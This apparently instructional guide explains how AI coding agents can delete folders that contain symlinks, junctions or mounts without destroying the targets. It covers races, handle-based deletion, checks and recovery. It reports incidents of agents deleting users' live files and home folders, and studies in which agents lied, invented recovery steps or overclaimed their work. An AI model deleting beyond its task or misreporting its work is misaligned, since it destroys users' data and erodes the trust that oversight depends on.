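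### Faults that developers left in place

Two Jenkins reports of such faults ended with the status "Won't Fix". *Git clean or wipeout workspace follows junction on Windows slaves* describes a cleanup that deleted files other jobs were using, and at least one other user had the same problem. In *Clean and sync incorrectly follows junction/directory symlinks on Windows*, a plugin deleted a shared folder of third-party code on Windows but removed only the link on Mac and Linux.

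Coene (2022) found in *Ant doesn't detect windows junctions as symlinks* that the build tool Ant deleted a file through a junction even with `followsymlinks="false"`. An Ant developer replied that Ant had probably never supported junctions properly. An option not to follow symlinks may therefore still follow junctions, so an agent shouldn't rely on the option's name.

The cleanup command in Subversion, a version-control system, failed more safely, stopping with "Access is denied" when it reached a junction, according to Olszowka (2020), in *svn cleanup --remove-unversioned throws E720005 in Windows*. An agent that gets such an error should remove the junction separately and then repeat the cleanup. Switching to a more forceful tool could delete the files in the junction's target.

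### Why some folders contain so many links

Package managers, which install the libraries that a program needs, can fill a folder with links. For example, pnpm installs JavaScript packages in a folder called `node_modules`. The files of each package are hard links to a central store, and pnpm adds a symlink for each dependency. The final example in pnpm's *Symlinked `node_modules` structure* has four symlinks for three packages. On Windows, pnpm uses junctions if it can't create symlinks, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

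By default, pnpm's symlinks lead to other folders inside the same `node_modules`, so a deletion that followed them would mostly destroy files it was going to delete anyway. But pnpm's *Global Virtual Store* describes an option that makes the links lead to a single folder shared by all the projects that use it. Following the links from one project would then delete packages that the others need.

The option is experimental and off by default for projects, but agents are especially likely to encounter it. pnpm's guide to running several AI agents on one repository, each in its own worktree, recommends it. A script that pnpm's developers use for their own repository also links a shared `.claude` folder into each new worktree. A deletion that followed that link would remove the Claude Code settings and approved commands for every worktree.

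Claude Code has a similar setting, `worktree.symlinkDirectories`, which links chosen folders from the main repository into each worktree. The documentation gives `node_modules` and `.cache` as examples. Claude Code links no folders by default.

Developers who lose installed packages can usually just reinstall them. The `npm link` command is riskier, because developers use it to connect a project to a package they are still writing. The target is then source code, possibly with changes that exist nowhere else. npm can also create junctions that lead back to a folder containing them. A user reported to OpenJDK that one of these sent a Java program into an apparently endless loop.

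Test copies and build folders contain links because the real data are too large to duplicate. The user in the Jenkins plugin report linked to a shared folder of about 18 gigabytes to avoid copying it for every build. The files that such a link points to are often worth far more than everything else in the test or build folder.

In a folder with thousands of links, the ones to worry about lead outside it. On Linux, this lists their targets, each one once:

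```
$ root=$(realpath /work/task)
$ find "$root" -type l -exec realpath {} + | grep -v "^$root/" | sort -u
```

### Mounted volumes

On Linux, `lstat` reports a mounted volume as an ordinary folder, just as it does a bind mount, so the pseudocode above would delete everything on the other disk. `rm -r` would also delete everything there, and only then fail with "Device or resource busy" when it tried to remove the empty folder.

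A different check is necessary. Each file system has its own device number, and a change in that number shows where another one begins:

```
$ stat -c '%d  %n' /Desk /Desk/*
2049  /Desk
2049  /Desk/old
2065  /Desk/photos
```

Here `photos` is on another volume. GNU `rm` makes this comparison if the user adds `--one-file-system`, and skips any folder whose number differs. The comparison misses a bind mount from the same file system, which has the same number. To find those too, the agent can list every mount below the folder:

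```
$ findmnt -rno TARGET | grep '^/Desk/'
/Desk/photos
```

If this prints anything, the agent should stop and ask before deleting `Desk`.

On Windows, mounted volumes and junctions share a reparse tag, so a program can treat one as the other. Until February 2026, the recursive version of .NET's `Directory.Delete` did this by calling the function for unmounting a volume on every item with the tag. That function always fails on a junction. .NET then removed the junction, but it still reported the earlier error and left the outer folder behind. The target was safe, and a second attempt worked. Copilot's fix discards the first error if the junction is removed successfully.

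### Removing the links first

An agent can remove the links before it deletes the folder, so that it doesn't depend on how any tool's recursive deletion treats them. Suppose a user wants to delete `C:\TestCopy`, which holds 200 files and three junctions to the three folders in `C:\Live`. Those folders contain no links, and people are using the 5,000 files in them.

The agent first counts the live files and lists the links:

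```
C:\>dir /A-D /S /B C:\Live | find /C /V ""
5000
C:\>dir /AL /S C:\TestCopy
12/01/2026  10:00 AM    <JUNCTION>     images [C:\Live\images]
12/01/2026  10:00 AM    <JUNCTION>     orders [C:\Live\orders]
12/01/2026  10:00 AM    <JUNCTION>     users [C:\Live\users]
```

It saves this list, because the test copy can't be rebuilt without the targets. Then it removes each junction with plain `rmdir`, lists the links again and counts the files that remain:

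```
C:\>rmdir C:\TestCopy\images
C:\>rmdir C:\TestCopy\orders
C:\>rmdir C:\TestCopy\users
C:\>dir /AL /S C:\TestCopy
File Not Found
C:\>dir /A-D /S /B C:\TestCopy | find /C /V ""
200
```

"File Not Found" means that no links are left. The count of 200 matches what the agent expected, and any other number would be a reason to stop. Only now does the agent use a recursive command:

```
C:\>rmdir /S /Q C:\TestCopy
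C:\>dir /A-D /S /B C:\Live | find /C /V ""
5000
```

A tool that followed the junctions would have deleted 5,200 files, 96% of them live. `C:\TestCopy` would be gone, as the user asked, and `C:\Live` would still show its three folders, so only a count of the files would reveal the loss. On a busy system the count may change by a few while the agent works, but a fall to zero would mean that the live files had been deleted.

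With hundreds of junctions, a loop can remove them:

```
C:\>for /F "delims=" %d in ('dir /AL /S /B C:\TestCopy') do rmdir "%d"
```

The agent should read the full listing before running the loop, and deal separately with any mounted volumes, whose targets are volume identifiers instead of paths. The loop won't remove file symlinks, which need `del`, or real folders that contain files.

On Linux and macOS, `find /srv/testcopy -type l -delete` removes all the symlinks, and `rm -r /srv/testcopy` deletes the rest. `rm -r` doesn't follow symlinks inside the folder, so removing them first matters less than on Windows, but it still helps if a build tool or script will do the deleting.

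## When a path changes between the check and the deletion

After a program checks a path but before it deletes what is there, another program may replace a folder at that path with a link. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

Suppose an agent is working in `/work/task`, and `data` is an ordinary folder there:

1. At 10:00 the agent checks `/work/task/data/tmp`. No name in the path is a link, so it asks the user for permission to delete `tmp`.
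2. At 10:02 a second agent, trying to save space, replaces `data` with a symlink to the shared folder `/srv/data`.
3. At 10:05 the user says yes, and the first agent runs `rm -r /work/task/data/tmp`. The system follows the new link, and `rm` deletes `/srv/data/tmp`.

The check and `rm` both worked correctly. The deletion went wrong because a path is "not a stable reference to a specific file object" (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, *Atomicity for Agents*, 2026).

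How much damage a change does depends on which name changed and which command runs:

| Change after the check | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The parent `data` becomes a link | `rm -r /work/task/data/tmp` | Deletes `tmp` in the link's target |
| `tmp` itself becomes a link | `rm -r /work/task/data/tmp` | Removes only the link |
| The link `reports-link` becomes a real folder | `rm /Desk/reports-link` | Fails; deletes nothing |
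| The link `reports-link` becomes a real folder | `rm -r /Desk/reports-link` | Deletes the folder and its contents |
| The link `reports-link` becomes a real file | `rm /Desk/reports-link` | Deletes the file |

### Accidents and attacks

Most such changes probably come from ordinary work that happens to fall between the check and the deletion. For example, an installer may replace a folder with a link to a shared store, a release script may change where `current` points, or the user may tidy up while the agent waits for an answer.

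An attacker can time the change deliberately, but gains from this only if the agent or tool can delete something the attacker can't. The usual victim is therefore a program with administrator rights that cleans up a folder where less trusted users can write. An agent's harness can also be vulnerable if it runs outside a container and deletes a folder that untrusted code inside the container can still change. Stopping that code before the cleanup prevents it from changing the path.

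### Deleting through a handle

Repeating the check just before the deletion makes accidents much less likely. If another program replaces `data` once an hour at a random moment, there is about a 17% chance that it does so during a ten-minute wait for approval. A second check a tenth of a second before the deletion reduces the chance of an undetected replacement to 1 in 36,000. An agent that deletes 200 items in a loop should check each one just before deleting it, not all of them at the start.

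A short gap is much weaker protection against an attacker, though, because the attacker can keep trying. In a discussion of this flaw on Python's bug tracker (2008), Mart Sõmermaa conceded that a second check would leave only a tiny gap but wrote that "this is not a real solution".

The better defence is to stop using the path. When a program opens a folder, the operating system gives it a handle, a reference to the folder itself. If someone later renames the folder or puts a link at its old path, the handle still refers to the original. The program can then open and delete entries relative to the handle:

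```
delete_in(parent, name):            # parent is an open handle
    folder = open_folder(parent, name), refusing to follow a link
    if that failed because name is not a folder:
        unlink_in(parent, name)     # a file or a link
        return
    for each entry in list_names(folder):
        delete_in(folder, entry)
    remove_empty_folder_in(parent, name)
```

The ordinary recursive algorithm checks whether an item is a link, then acts on the result. Here, a single system call opens the folder but fails if `name` is a link, so `name` cannot change between the check and the opening. If `name` becomes a link just before that call, the program removes the link. If it becomes a link later, the program already has the real folder open, and the final step fails.

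This limits the damage but doesn't prevent every mistake. Another program could still swap one file for another with the same name in the same folder because, as a participant in the 2008 discussion pointed out, a program can't check a file's identity and remove it in one indivisible step.

The program also has to open the right parent folder. According to RustSec (2023), a Rust add-on library, also called `remove_dir_all`, had a flaw of this kind on every operating system. Someone could replace the parent folder after a program requested the deletion but before the library started work.

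### Python and Rust

Python's `shutil.rmtree` has had protection since version 3.3, released nearly four years after the 2008 report. Its method differs slightly from the pseudocode. According to a developer's explanation on Python's bug tracker, `rmtree` records each subfolder's identity, opens the subfolder, and stops with an error if the opened folder's identity doesn't match the recorded one.

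The protection depends on the platform. The documentation, Python's *shutil*, states that `rmtree` uses the resistant version wherever the system supports the necessary handle-based functions, and that elsewhere it remains "susceptible to a symlink attack". It doesn't list the unprotected systems, but Windows is one, because Python's file functions don't accept folder handles there. The change in Python 3.8 that stopped `rmtree` from emptying junctions on Windows is a separate fix and doesn't close the gap. A program can look up which version it has:

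```
$ python3 -c 'import shutil; print(shutil.rmtree.avoids_symlink_attacks)'
True
```

Rust's standard function for the same job, `remove_dir_all`, was meant from the beginning to spare the targets of links, and it did except in a race condition. Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2022-21658)* (2022) explains that the function checked whether an item was a link and then deleted it by path. In the group's experiments, an attack worked reliably "within a couple of seconds". Someone had reported the problem in 2018, but the group didn't recognize how serious it was.

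The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.58.0, and version 1.58.1 fixed it by telling the system not to follow links. The advisory warns programmers that adding their own check before calling the function wouldn't help, because the path could still change between that check and the deletion.

| | Python `shutil.rmtree` | Rust `remove_dir_all` |
|---|---|---|
| Protected since | 3.3 | 1.58.1 |
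| Linux and current macOS | Yes | Yes |
| Windows | No | Yes |
| Other exceptions | Any system without the handle-based functions | Miri, QNX, Redox OS and VxWorks |

The list of Rust exceptions comes from Rust's source code as of July 2026. Miri is a tool for testing Rust programs, and the other three are less common operating systems. Rust's *Struct Dir* describes a folder-handle type, still experimental, that has its own deletion methods. On systems without folder handles, the type stores a path instead, with no guarantee against races.

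New software still has this problem. According to Funk, the audit of Ubuntu's Rust tools found 113 issues, including races, 44 of which received public vulnerability numbers. In one case the developers had written the handle-based protection but enabled it only on Linux, which left macOS and FreeBSD exposed (Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026)).

### The longer gap in an agent's work

Inside a deletion tool, the gap between the check and the deletion usually lasts a fraction of a second. An agent that checks a path with one command and deletes it with another adds a much longer gap, which `rmtree` can't close. In the example at the start, `data` was already a link when the deletion began, so even a perfectly written tool would have opened `/srv/data/tmp` and emptied it.

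Waiting for approval stretches the gap between the check and the deletion to minutes or hours. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) calls an approval a "stale approval" when the person's decision was right at the time the agent asked for it, but the facts behind it have since changed. The remedy is either to keep those facts from changing during the wait or to check them again when the answer arrives. For a deletion, checking again is usually easier, since locking a shared folder for an hour would hold up everyone else.

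Agents working in parallel can also invalidate each other's checks without touching the same files. In Peng's example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits, and two agents each ask to spend one more. Both checks pass, and the team spends 11. Similarly, two agents freeing space could both see that `Reports` exists in two places and each delete a different copy. Giving each agent its own worktree prevents some of these collisions, but not those in folders the worktrees share through links.

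*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes tying an approval to the state of things when the person gave it. Under its design, EffectMatch, a changed target voids the approval, and each approval works only once, so a second worker or a retry can't reuse it. If someone approves paying an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the agent has to ask again. Similarly, an approval to delete `tmp` could lapse if `data` is no longer the same folder.

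An agent can do this itself on Linux or macOS with Python 3.11 or later. During the check, it records the device and inode numbers of the parent folder. After approval, one program opens the parent, compares the numbers and deletes through the handle:

```python
import os, shutil

def delete_in(parent, name, approved):  # approved = (device, inode)
    if name in ("", ".", "..") or "/" in name:
        raise ValueError("name must be a plain name")
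    fd = os.open(parent, os.O_RDONLY | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_NOFOLLOW)
    try:
        now = os.fstat(fd)
        if (now.st_dev, now.st_ino) != approved:
            raise RuntimeError("the parent folder has changed")
        shutil.rmtree(name, dir_fd=fd)
    finally:
        os.close(fd)
```

In the example, `os.open` would fail because `data` had become a link. If a folder higher up had changed, the numbers wouldn't match. To remove a link instead of a folder, the agent replaces the `rmtree` line with `os.unlink(name, dir_fd=fd)`, which fails if a real folder has taken the link's place. The function doesn't check whether `tmp` contains the same files as before, so after a long wait the agent should also list them again. A small risk remains that a new folder has received a deleted folder's inode number.

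A shell command can do nearly as well, because a process's working folder acts like a handle:

```
$ (cd -P /work/task/data && [ "$(realpath .)" = /work/task/data ] && rm -r -- tmp)
```

The command enters the folder, checks its real path, and only then deletes `tmp` from there. If `data` now leads to `/srv/data`, the comparison fails and nothing is deleted. All three steps have to be in one command because a harness may start a new shell for each tool call.

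### Experiments on agents

Few studies examine this gap in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers by topic and found only two on these races. The two main experiments, from 2025 and 2026, involve no file deletions, so they show how agents handle outdated information but not how often a link causes data loss.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls, in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. By hand, they judged that 56 of them contained a possible race. They then tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model:

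- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Automatic monitoring** for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- **Fusing two tool calls into one** cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

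With all three defences, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only about three tasks out of 66. Fusing the calls was the most useful defence, and the Python function and shell command above apply the same idea to deletion.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents that operate web browsers. In 14 cases, nine on artificial pages and five on real websites, something changed while the agent was deciding what to do. A pop-up might cover a button, or a price might rise above the user's limit. Every agent failed in some cases, and seven failed in all 14.

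The other three agents did better when the page layout changed, because they selected elements directly instead of clicking at screen coordinates. They still found an element if it had moved, and if it had disappeared, the action usually failed instead of affecting something else. A folder handle has the same advantage over a path. But these agents still bought at the wrong price, just as a handle to the right folder doesn't show that someone has since saved new work in it.

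Jiang and colleagues also tried two remedies on one of the agents that had failed everywhere, running each case ten times. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page changes made no measurable difference. Software that checked for changes immediately before each action stopped all the failures and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. It still left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action, compared with roughly 10 seconds of planning without it. This is strong evidence for putting the second check in the code that performs the deletion rather than relying on a warning in the prompt.

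## Confirming the result and recovering a deleted target

A deletion command can report success whether it removed the link, emptied the target, or did nothing because the agent misspelled a name. The agent has to know what was there beforehand to tell which happened.

### Comparing before and after

Before removing a link, the agent should record the link's full path, its type, the path it stores and a simple measure of the target. On Linux:

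```
$ stat -c '%n: %F' /Desk/reports-link
/Desk/reports-link: symbolic link
$ readlink /Desk/reports-link
/Reports
$ find /Reports/ -type f -printf '%s\n' |
    awk '{ s += $1; n++ } END { printf "%.0f bytes, %d files\n", s, n }'
18432 bytes, 3 files
```

The slash at the end of `/Reports/` makes `find` enter the folder even if `/Reports` is itself a link. The slash is safe here because this `find` command only reads. In PowerShell, `Get-ChildItem C:\Reports -Recurse -File -Force | Measure-Object -Property Length -Sum` gives the same two numbers.

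The agent should save these results in a file outside both folders, because its memory of a long session may be incomplete. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 28 of them, the user's instructions had dropped out of the agent's context. This can happen when a harness condenses a long session, and a file count could be lost the same way.

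After the removal, the agent checks the link's name and measures the target again:

```
$ [ -e /Desk/reports-link ] || [ -L /Desk/reports-link ] || echo "name is gone"
name is gone
$ find /Reports/ -type f -printf '%s\n' |
    awk '{ s += $1; n++ } END { printf "%.0f bytes, %d files\n", s, n }'
18432 bytes, 3 files
```

Both tests of the name are necessary, because `-e` alone would miss a link that the deletion left dangling.

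| Link's name | Target | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gone | Unchanged | The command removed only the link |
| Gone | Missing or empty | A tool followed the link, then removed it too |
| Still there | Empty | `rm -r` with a slash on Linux, or `del` on a junction |
| Still there | Missing | `rm -r` with a slash on a Mac, or a program that resolved the link first |
| Still there | Unchanged | The command failed or acted on another path |

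An equal count is good evidence that nobody emptied the target, but it doesn't prove that the contents are the same. *BagIt* (Kunze, 2018), a standard for packaging digital files, uses the same pair of numbers only as a quick test for missing files. In its example, `279164409832.1198` means 1,198 files totaling 279,164,409,832 bytes. The standard requires checksums, short codes computed from each file's contents, before a program can call the package valid.

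The file count and total size can stay the same even if a program deleted one file and created another of the same size, or overwrote a file without changing its length. The count also covers only `Reports` itself, so if `Reports` contains a link to `/Archive`, a deletion could empty `/Archive` without changing either number. BioCompute, a standard for documenting biological data analysis, recommends omitting both numbers when the data include hard or soft links.

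Comparing checksums taken before and after the deletion would confirm almost instantly that three small files are unchanged. For 700 GB on a disk that reads 500 MB a second, computing them would take about 23 minutes each time. That is hard to justify for removing one link with plain `rm`, but may be worthwhile when running an unfamiliar cleanup tool near irreplaceable files.

### Signs that a deletion is going through a link

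Removing a link changes one entry in a folder and normally takes a fraction of a second. If the command is still running after several seconds, it may be deleting the target's contents. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's account of losing 48,218 files to Claude Code. At a steady rate, that is about 470 files a second, so stopping the deletion after ten seconds would have saved roughly 90% of them. A short running time doesn't rule out a mistake, though, because deleting a small target, such as the three files in `Reports`, takes about as long as removing the link.

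The output of `rm -v`, which lists each item it deletes, can give a clearer warning. For a link, it should print one line, `removed '/Desk/reports-link'`. If it prints `removed '/Desk/reports-link/budget.txt'`, it is deleting the target's files. An agent that only looks for paths outside `/Desk` would miss this. A program that resolves the link before deleting prints `/Reports/budget.txt` instead, which is easier to notice.

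A sharp rise in free space is another sign that the target was deleted, because a link takes up almost no space. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a cleanup that freed 700 GB, which turned out to be Sebastien Guillemot's entire data folder, including a week's work. The reported cause was a variable collision rather than a link, but deleting a link's target would free space in the same way.

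The files may be gone even if free space doesn't rise, because open programs, snapshots and other hard links can keep the space occupied.

Many harnesses return a command's output only when the command ends, which is too late to stop it. For a cleanup script that should take a few seconds, the agent can set a time limit, for example by running `timeout 10 ./clean.sh` on Linux. It can also run the script in the background and read the output as it appears.

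### What to do at once

1. **Stop the deletion.** Ending a script may leave the programs it started still running, so the agent should check for those too. On Windows, `taskkill /PID 1234 /T /F` ends a process and its children.
2. **Stop writing to the disk.** Windows marks a deleted file's space as free, and the data may survive until something overwrites them, according to Microsoft. Downloads, software builds and installing a recovery program on the same disk all reduce the chances of recovery.
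3. **Pause syncing and scheduled backups.** The deletion may not have reached the cloud or the user's other computers yet. A mirroring backup could also delete its copies to match.
4. **Tell the user** before trying any repair that changes files.

Programs that have the target's files open should stay open. On Linux, `lsof +L1` lists deleted files that a process is still using, and the agent can copy one to another disk with a command such as `cp /proc/4120/fd/7 /media/usb/notes.txt`. Restarting the computer would make it impossible to recover the files this way.

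A hurried repair can do more damage than the original mistake. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an error, mistook the user's home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it.

### Recovery routes

| Route | What it can restore | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recreating the link | The link | Doesn't restore the target |
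| Recycle Bin or Trash | Items someone moved there | Most deletion commands bypass it |
| File-system snapshot | The target as it was at an earlier time | The snapshot has to include the target |
| Backup or cloud version history | An earlier copy of the target | Misses later changes, and old versions may expire |
| Git | Tracked files | Useless if the deletion also removed the history |
| Recovery software | Some deleted files | Fails once new data overwrite them |

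If only the link is missing, the agent can recreate it from the stored path. On Linux, `ln -sT /Reports /Desk/reports-link` is safer than plain `ln -s` because `-T` makes the command fail if `reports-link` already exists. Plain `ln -s` would follow the existing link and put a new one inside `Reports`.

The bin takes seconds to check, but it usually won't contain a target that an agent deleted by mistake. On Linux and macOS, `rm`, `unlink` and `find -delete` bypass the bin, as does Python's `shutil.rmtree`. *Deleting files with sending them to Recycle Bin* (DOSadnie, 2023) describes the same problem with `del` on Windows, and *How do I move a file to the recycle bin using PowerShell* (Shahine) describes it with PowerShell's `rm`. File Explorer doesn't always use the bin either, and an answer in *Always move deleted files to recycle bin* (2020) gives flash drives as an exception.

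A snapshot or backup helps only if it includes the target. Backup programs often save a symlink as a link, so a backup of `Desk` may contain the text `/Reports` but none of the three files. Snapshots on ZFS and Btrfs file systems have a similar limit. Zhong and colleagues point out that snapshots of individual folders cover only the folders someone selected in advance. Rolling back a whole file system can discard unrelated work, so it is usually better to copy the missing files out of the snapshot.

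Deleting a synced file doesn't necessarily delete its earlier versions. In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Cross (2026) reports that William Baude, a law professor, asked Claude to renumber some pages in November 2026 and came back from lunch to find a syllabus and a year of lecture notes deleted. He recovered them from Dropbox's version history, which Claude couldn't reach. The article comes from a minor outlet and doesn't establish why Claude deleted the files.

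Git can restore tracked files, but not files outside the repository or files the user has told it to ignore. Ignored files often include large data files and passwords. Git stores a repository's history in an ordinary folder called `.git`. If the only history of `Reports` is in `/Reports/.git`, a tool that empties `Reports` deletes the history too, as reportedly happened in the 48,218-file deletion. A copy on a server survives this, but it contains only the commits that someone pushed there.

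If `.git` still exists, `git ls-files --deleted` lists the missing tracked files. The agent should restore only those files, because `git restore .` would also overwrite uncommitted changes in tracked files that weren't deleted.

Recovery software is the last resort. The manual page for `rm` from GNU coreutils, the standard Linux command-line tools, warns only that someone might recover part of a deleted file "given sufficient expertise and/or time". On Windows, Microsoft offers a free command-line tool, Windows File Recovery, which doesn't support cloud storage or network shares. This command searches drive `C:` and saves what it finds to drive `E:`:

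```
C:\>winfr C: E: /regular /n \Reports\
```

Installing a recovery tool on `C:` could overwrite the deleted files, so it is safer to connect the disk to another computer and run the tool there. On solid-state drives, the operating system often sends a command that allows the drive to erase deleted data, so there may soon be nothing left to recover.

### Moving items to a bin instead

The bin is mainly useful for real files, since an agent can recreate a link from its stored path. A reply in *Permanently delete files instead of moving to Windows Recycle Bin*, a forum thread about the media program Plex, says that Plex began using the bin at users' request because "not every deletion command is intended".

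Permanent deletion makes sense when the user has confirmed the exact target and either needs the space immediately or wants private files gone. It may still leave recoverable data, so a user who is giving away a computer needs to erase the disk properly.

On a Linux desktop, `gio trash` moves an item to the trash. PowerShell users can install an add-on that provides `Remove-ItemSafely`, but the agent should test it on a dummy file first. An older safe-deletion command on PowerShell Gallery, a site for sharing PowerShell add-ons, deletes items permanently if the user adds `-Recurse`, `-Force` or `-LiteralPath`, which agents often do. A newer version there can also restore an item from the bin by its original path.

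### Reporting a mistake

Coding agents' reports of their own work are often unreliable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In a separate set of cases where users had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 12.7 minutes of agent time. After a deletion, that is long enough for a sync program to copy the deletion to other devices or for new data to overwrite the deleted files.

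The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected are closer to this situation. Of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologized in 21%, and lied in 11%, sometimes by inventing recovery steps. People are more likely to post about the worst cases, so these figures probably overstate how often agents react badly.

Even "I checked the folder" needs evidence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of test runs, and that in most of their reports on those runs they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An agent that has checked a target should therefore give the count it obtained, and the command if the user may want to repeat the check.

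After a mistake, the user needs to know which command ran, what it deleted, what remains, what the agent hasn't checked and what to avoid doing next. For example, if an agent on Linux had added a slash to the link's name:

> I deleted `budget.txt`, `notes.txt` and `plan.txt` by mistake at 10:05. I ran `rm -r /Desk/reports-link/` to remove a link, but the slash at the end made it delete the files in the real folder, `/Reports`. The link and the empty folder are still there. The contents of `budget.txt` are also in `/Desk/figures.txt`. I haven't found copies of the other two, and they won't be in the trash because `rm` doesn't use it. I've stopped work. Could you please avoid saving or installing anything on this disk, and pause any syncing or backups of `/Reports`? Do you have a backup from before 10:05?

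The agent that deleted a user's home folder reportedly wrote "Sorry, typo", which gives the user nothing to act on. An agent can apologize, but the user needs the details of the deletion more urgently.

If the user recovers some files, the agent should compare them with the earlier record and report any differences. A backup from Tuesday can restore all three file names but lack everything the user wrote on Wednesday, so saying "I restored your files" without giving the backup's date would be misleading.

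## Cases in which AI agents deleted files through links

Two public reports describe an AI agent deleting a user's files through links. Both involve Claude Code and junctions on Windows, and the evidence for both comes mainly from the people who lost the files. Anthropic has also documented and fixed a fault in Claude Code that could cause this kind of loss. Far more reports describe agents that deleted the wrong folder because of a mistake in the path, with no link involved.

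### The September 2026 incident

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest published account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something': Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"), and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarizes the TechRadar article, so it adds no independent evidence.

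According to SC Media UK, the agent was repairing software that analyzes historical stock-options data, and most of its tasks went well. The loss happened while it was rebuilding a testing environment, apparently the same thing that Antipov calls a mirror of the project. Antipov gives this sequence:

1. The developer asked the agent to refresh the mirror.
2. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place.
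3. It wrote a script of its own to delete the old copy.
4. The old copy contained 614 junctions. By the developer's analysis, the script left the junctions themselves alone but went into the folders behind them and deleted the live project's files.
5. After the script had finished, the agent wrote to the developer. Antipov's Russian version of the message translates as "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

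The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror. The developer attributes the other 48,218, about 87%, to the live project, whose files the agent had no reason to touch.

Counting the mirror's own files without following links would have given 7,332 before the script started. If the script had refused to delete more than that, it would have stopped after about 14 seconds, assuming it deleted files at a steady rate. It might have deleted some live files by then, but at least 40,886 would have survived.

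The deletion also damaged the project's `.git` folder. If the developer's explanation is right, at least one junction must have pointed to that folder or one containing it. SC Media UK reports that the deletion damaged Git's object database, which stores the saved versions of every file, and that the history was unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

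Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK mentions what the developer had told the agent to leave alone, so it isn't clear whether the agent broke an instruction. Even a clear order to stay out of the live project might not have helped, because a script that follows junctions can reach live files through paths that all begin with the mirror's folder. An agent reading those paths could wrongly treat the deletions as allowed.

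The developer's explanation is plausible, because Jenkins and other tools have made the same mistake with junctions. But Antipov doesn't include the script or name its language, so outsiders can't check which test failed or whether the script tested for links.

### Issue 29249 and the worktree fix

The other case is issue 29249 in Claude Code's public issue tracker. Claude Code followed junctions while removing the worktrees of a pnpm monorepo (one repository that holds several packages) and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders, according to a one-line summary in Zhong and colleagues' study of agents' misuse of files.

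A Windows profile normally includes the user's documents, desktop and downloads. Zhong and colleagues don't explain how the junctions led there, although pnpm's links normally stay inside `node_modules`.

The study covers reports up to March 2026. In July 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.205 of Claude Code. The release note on GitHub lists a fix for "Windows worktree removal deleting files outside the worktree" when the worktree contained a junction or folder symlink.

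According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, removing a worktree on Windows in versions of Claude Code before 2.1.205 could delete the folder that a link pointed to if the link was in a subfolder of the worktree. Since 2.1.205, Claude Code deletes the link and keeps the target.

Issue 29249 fits this fault well because each package in a pnpm monorepo normally has its own `node_modules` folder, so many of the links are in subfolders. But Anthropic doesn't mention the issue in the release note, and Zhong and colleagues don't say whether Claude Code's own cleanup code removed the worktrees or the model wrote a command to do it. The fix doesn't cover commands the model writes.

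The old fault was more dangerous because Claude Code can remove a worktree without asking. When a user exits an unnamed session, Claude Code deletes the worktree if it has no changed or untracked files and no new commits. It also deletes the worktree when a subagent, a helper that works on part of a task, finishes without making changes.

The check for a clean worktree covers work that the user might lose inside it. Most projects configure Git to ignore `node_modules`, and Git doesn't normally list ignored files as untracked. A worktree full of links could therefore pass as clean, and Claude Code versions before 2.1.205 could have removed it without asking the user, emptying a folder elsewhere. Windows users can run `claude --version` to check their version.

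### A faulty harness and a faulty script

Updating Claude Code fixes the worktree fault, but it wouldn't have prevented the September incident, which happened about two months after the fix. Anthropic's fix changed Claude Code's routine for removing worktrees, but the model wrote the September script during the session, and Claude Code ran it like any other command.

| | Worktree removal before 2.1.205 | The September 2026 script |
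|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the deletion code | Anthropic's developers | The model, during the task |
| Who was at risk | Windows users whose worktrees had links in subfolders | The user who ran that script |
| Whether updating Claude Code helps | Yes | No |
| How to find the fault in advance | Test each version on dummy folders | Test each new script on dummy folders |

A fault in the harness affects many people, but the developers can fix it for all of them once someone reports it. A model can write a safe deletion script in one session and an unsafe one in the next, and usually no person has read either. An agent therefore has good reason to call an existing, tested deletion function instead of writing a loop, and to remove the links first on Windows.

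The agent in September could also have stopped earlier, when it replaced a working script that couldn't achieve the agent's goal with one that deleted a whole folder tree. Before switching from updating files to deleting them, an agent should at least list the links in the folder with `dir /AL /S`.

### Other agents, Linux and macOS

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports covering 13 harnesses and published a short summary of each. Only the summary of issue 29249 mentions a deletion through a link. Three others mention symlinks but don't describe a deletion. In all three, the sandbox that restricts file access by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed because the home folder, the temporary folder or Codex's settings folder was a symlink.

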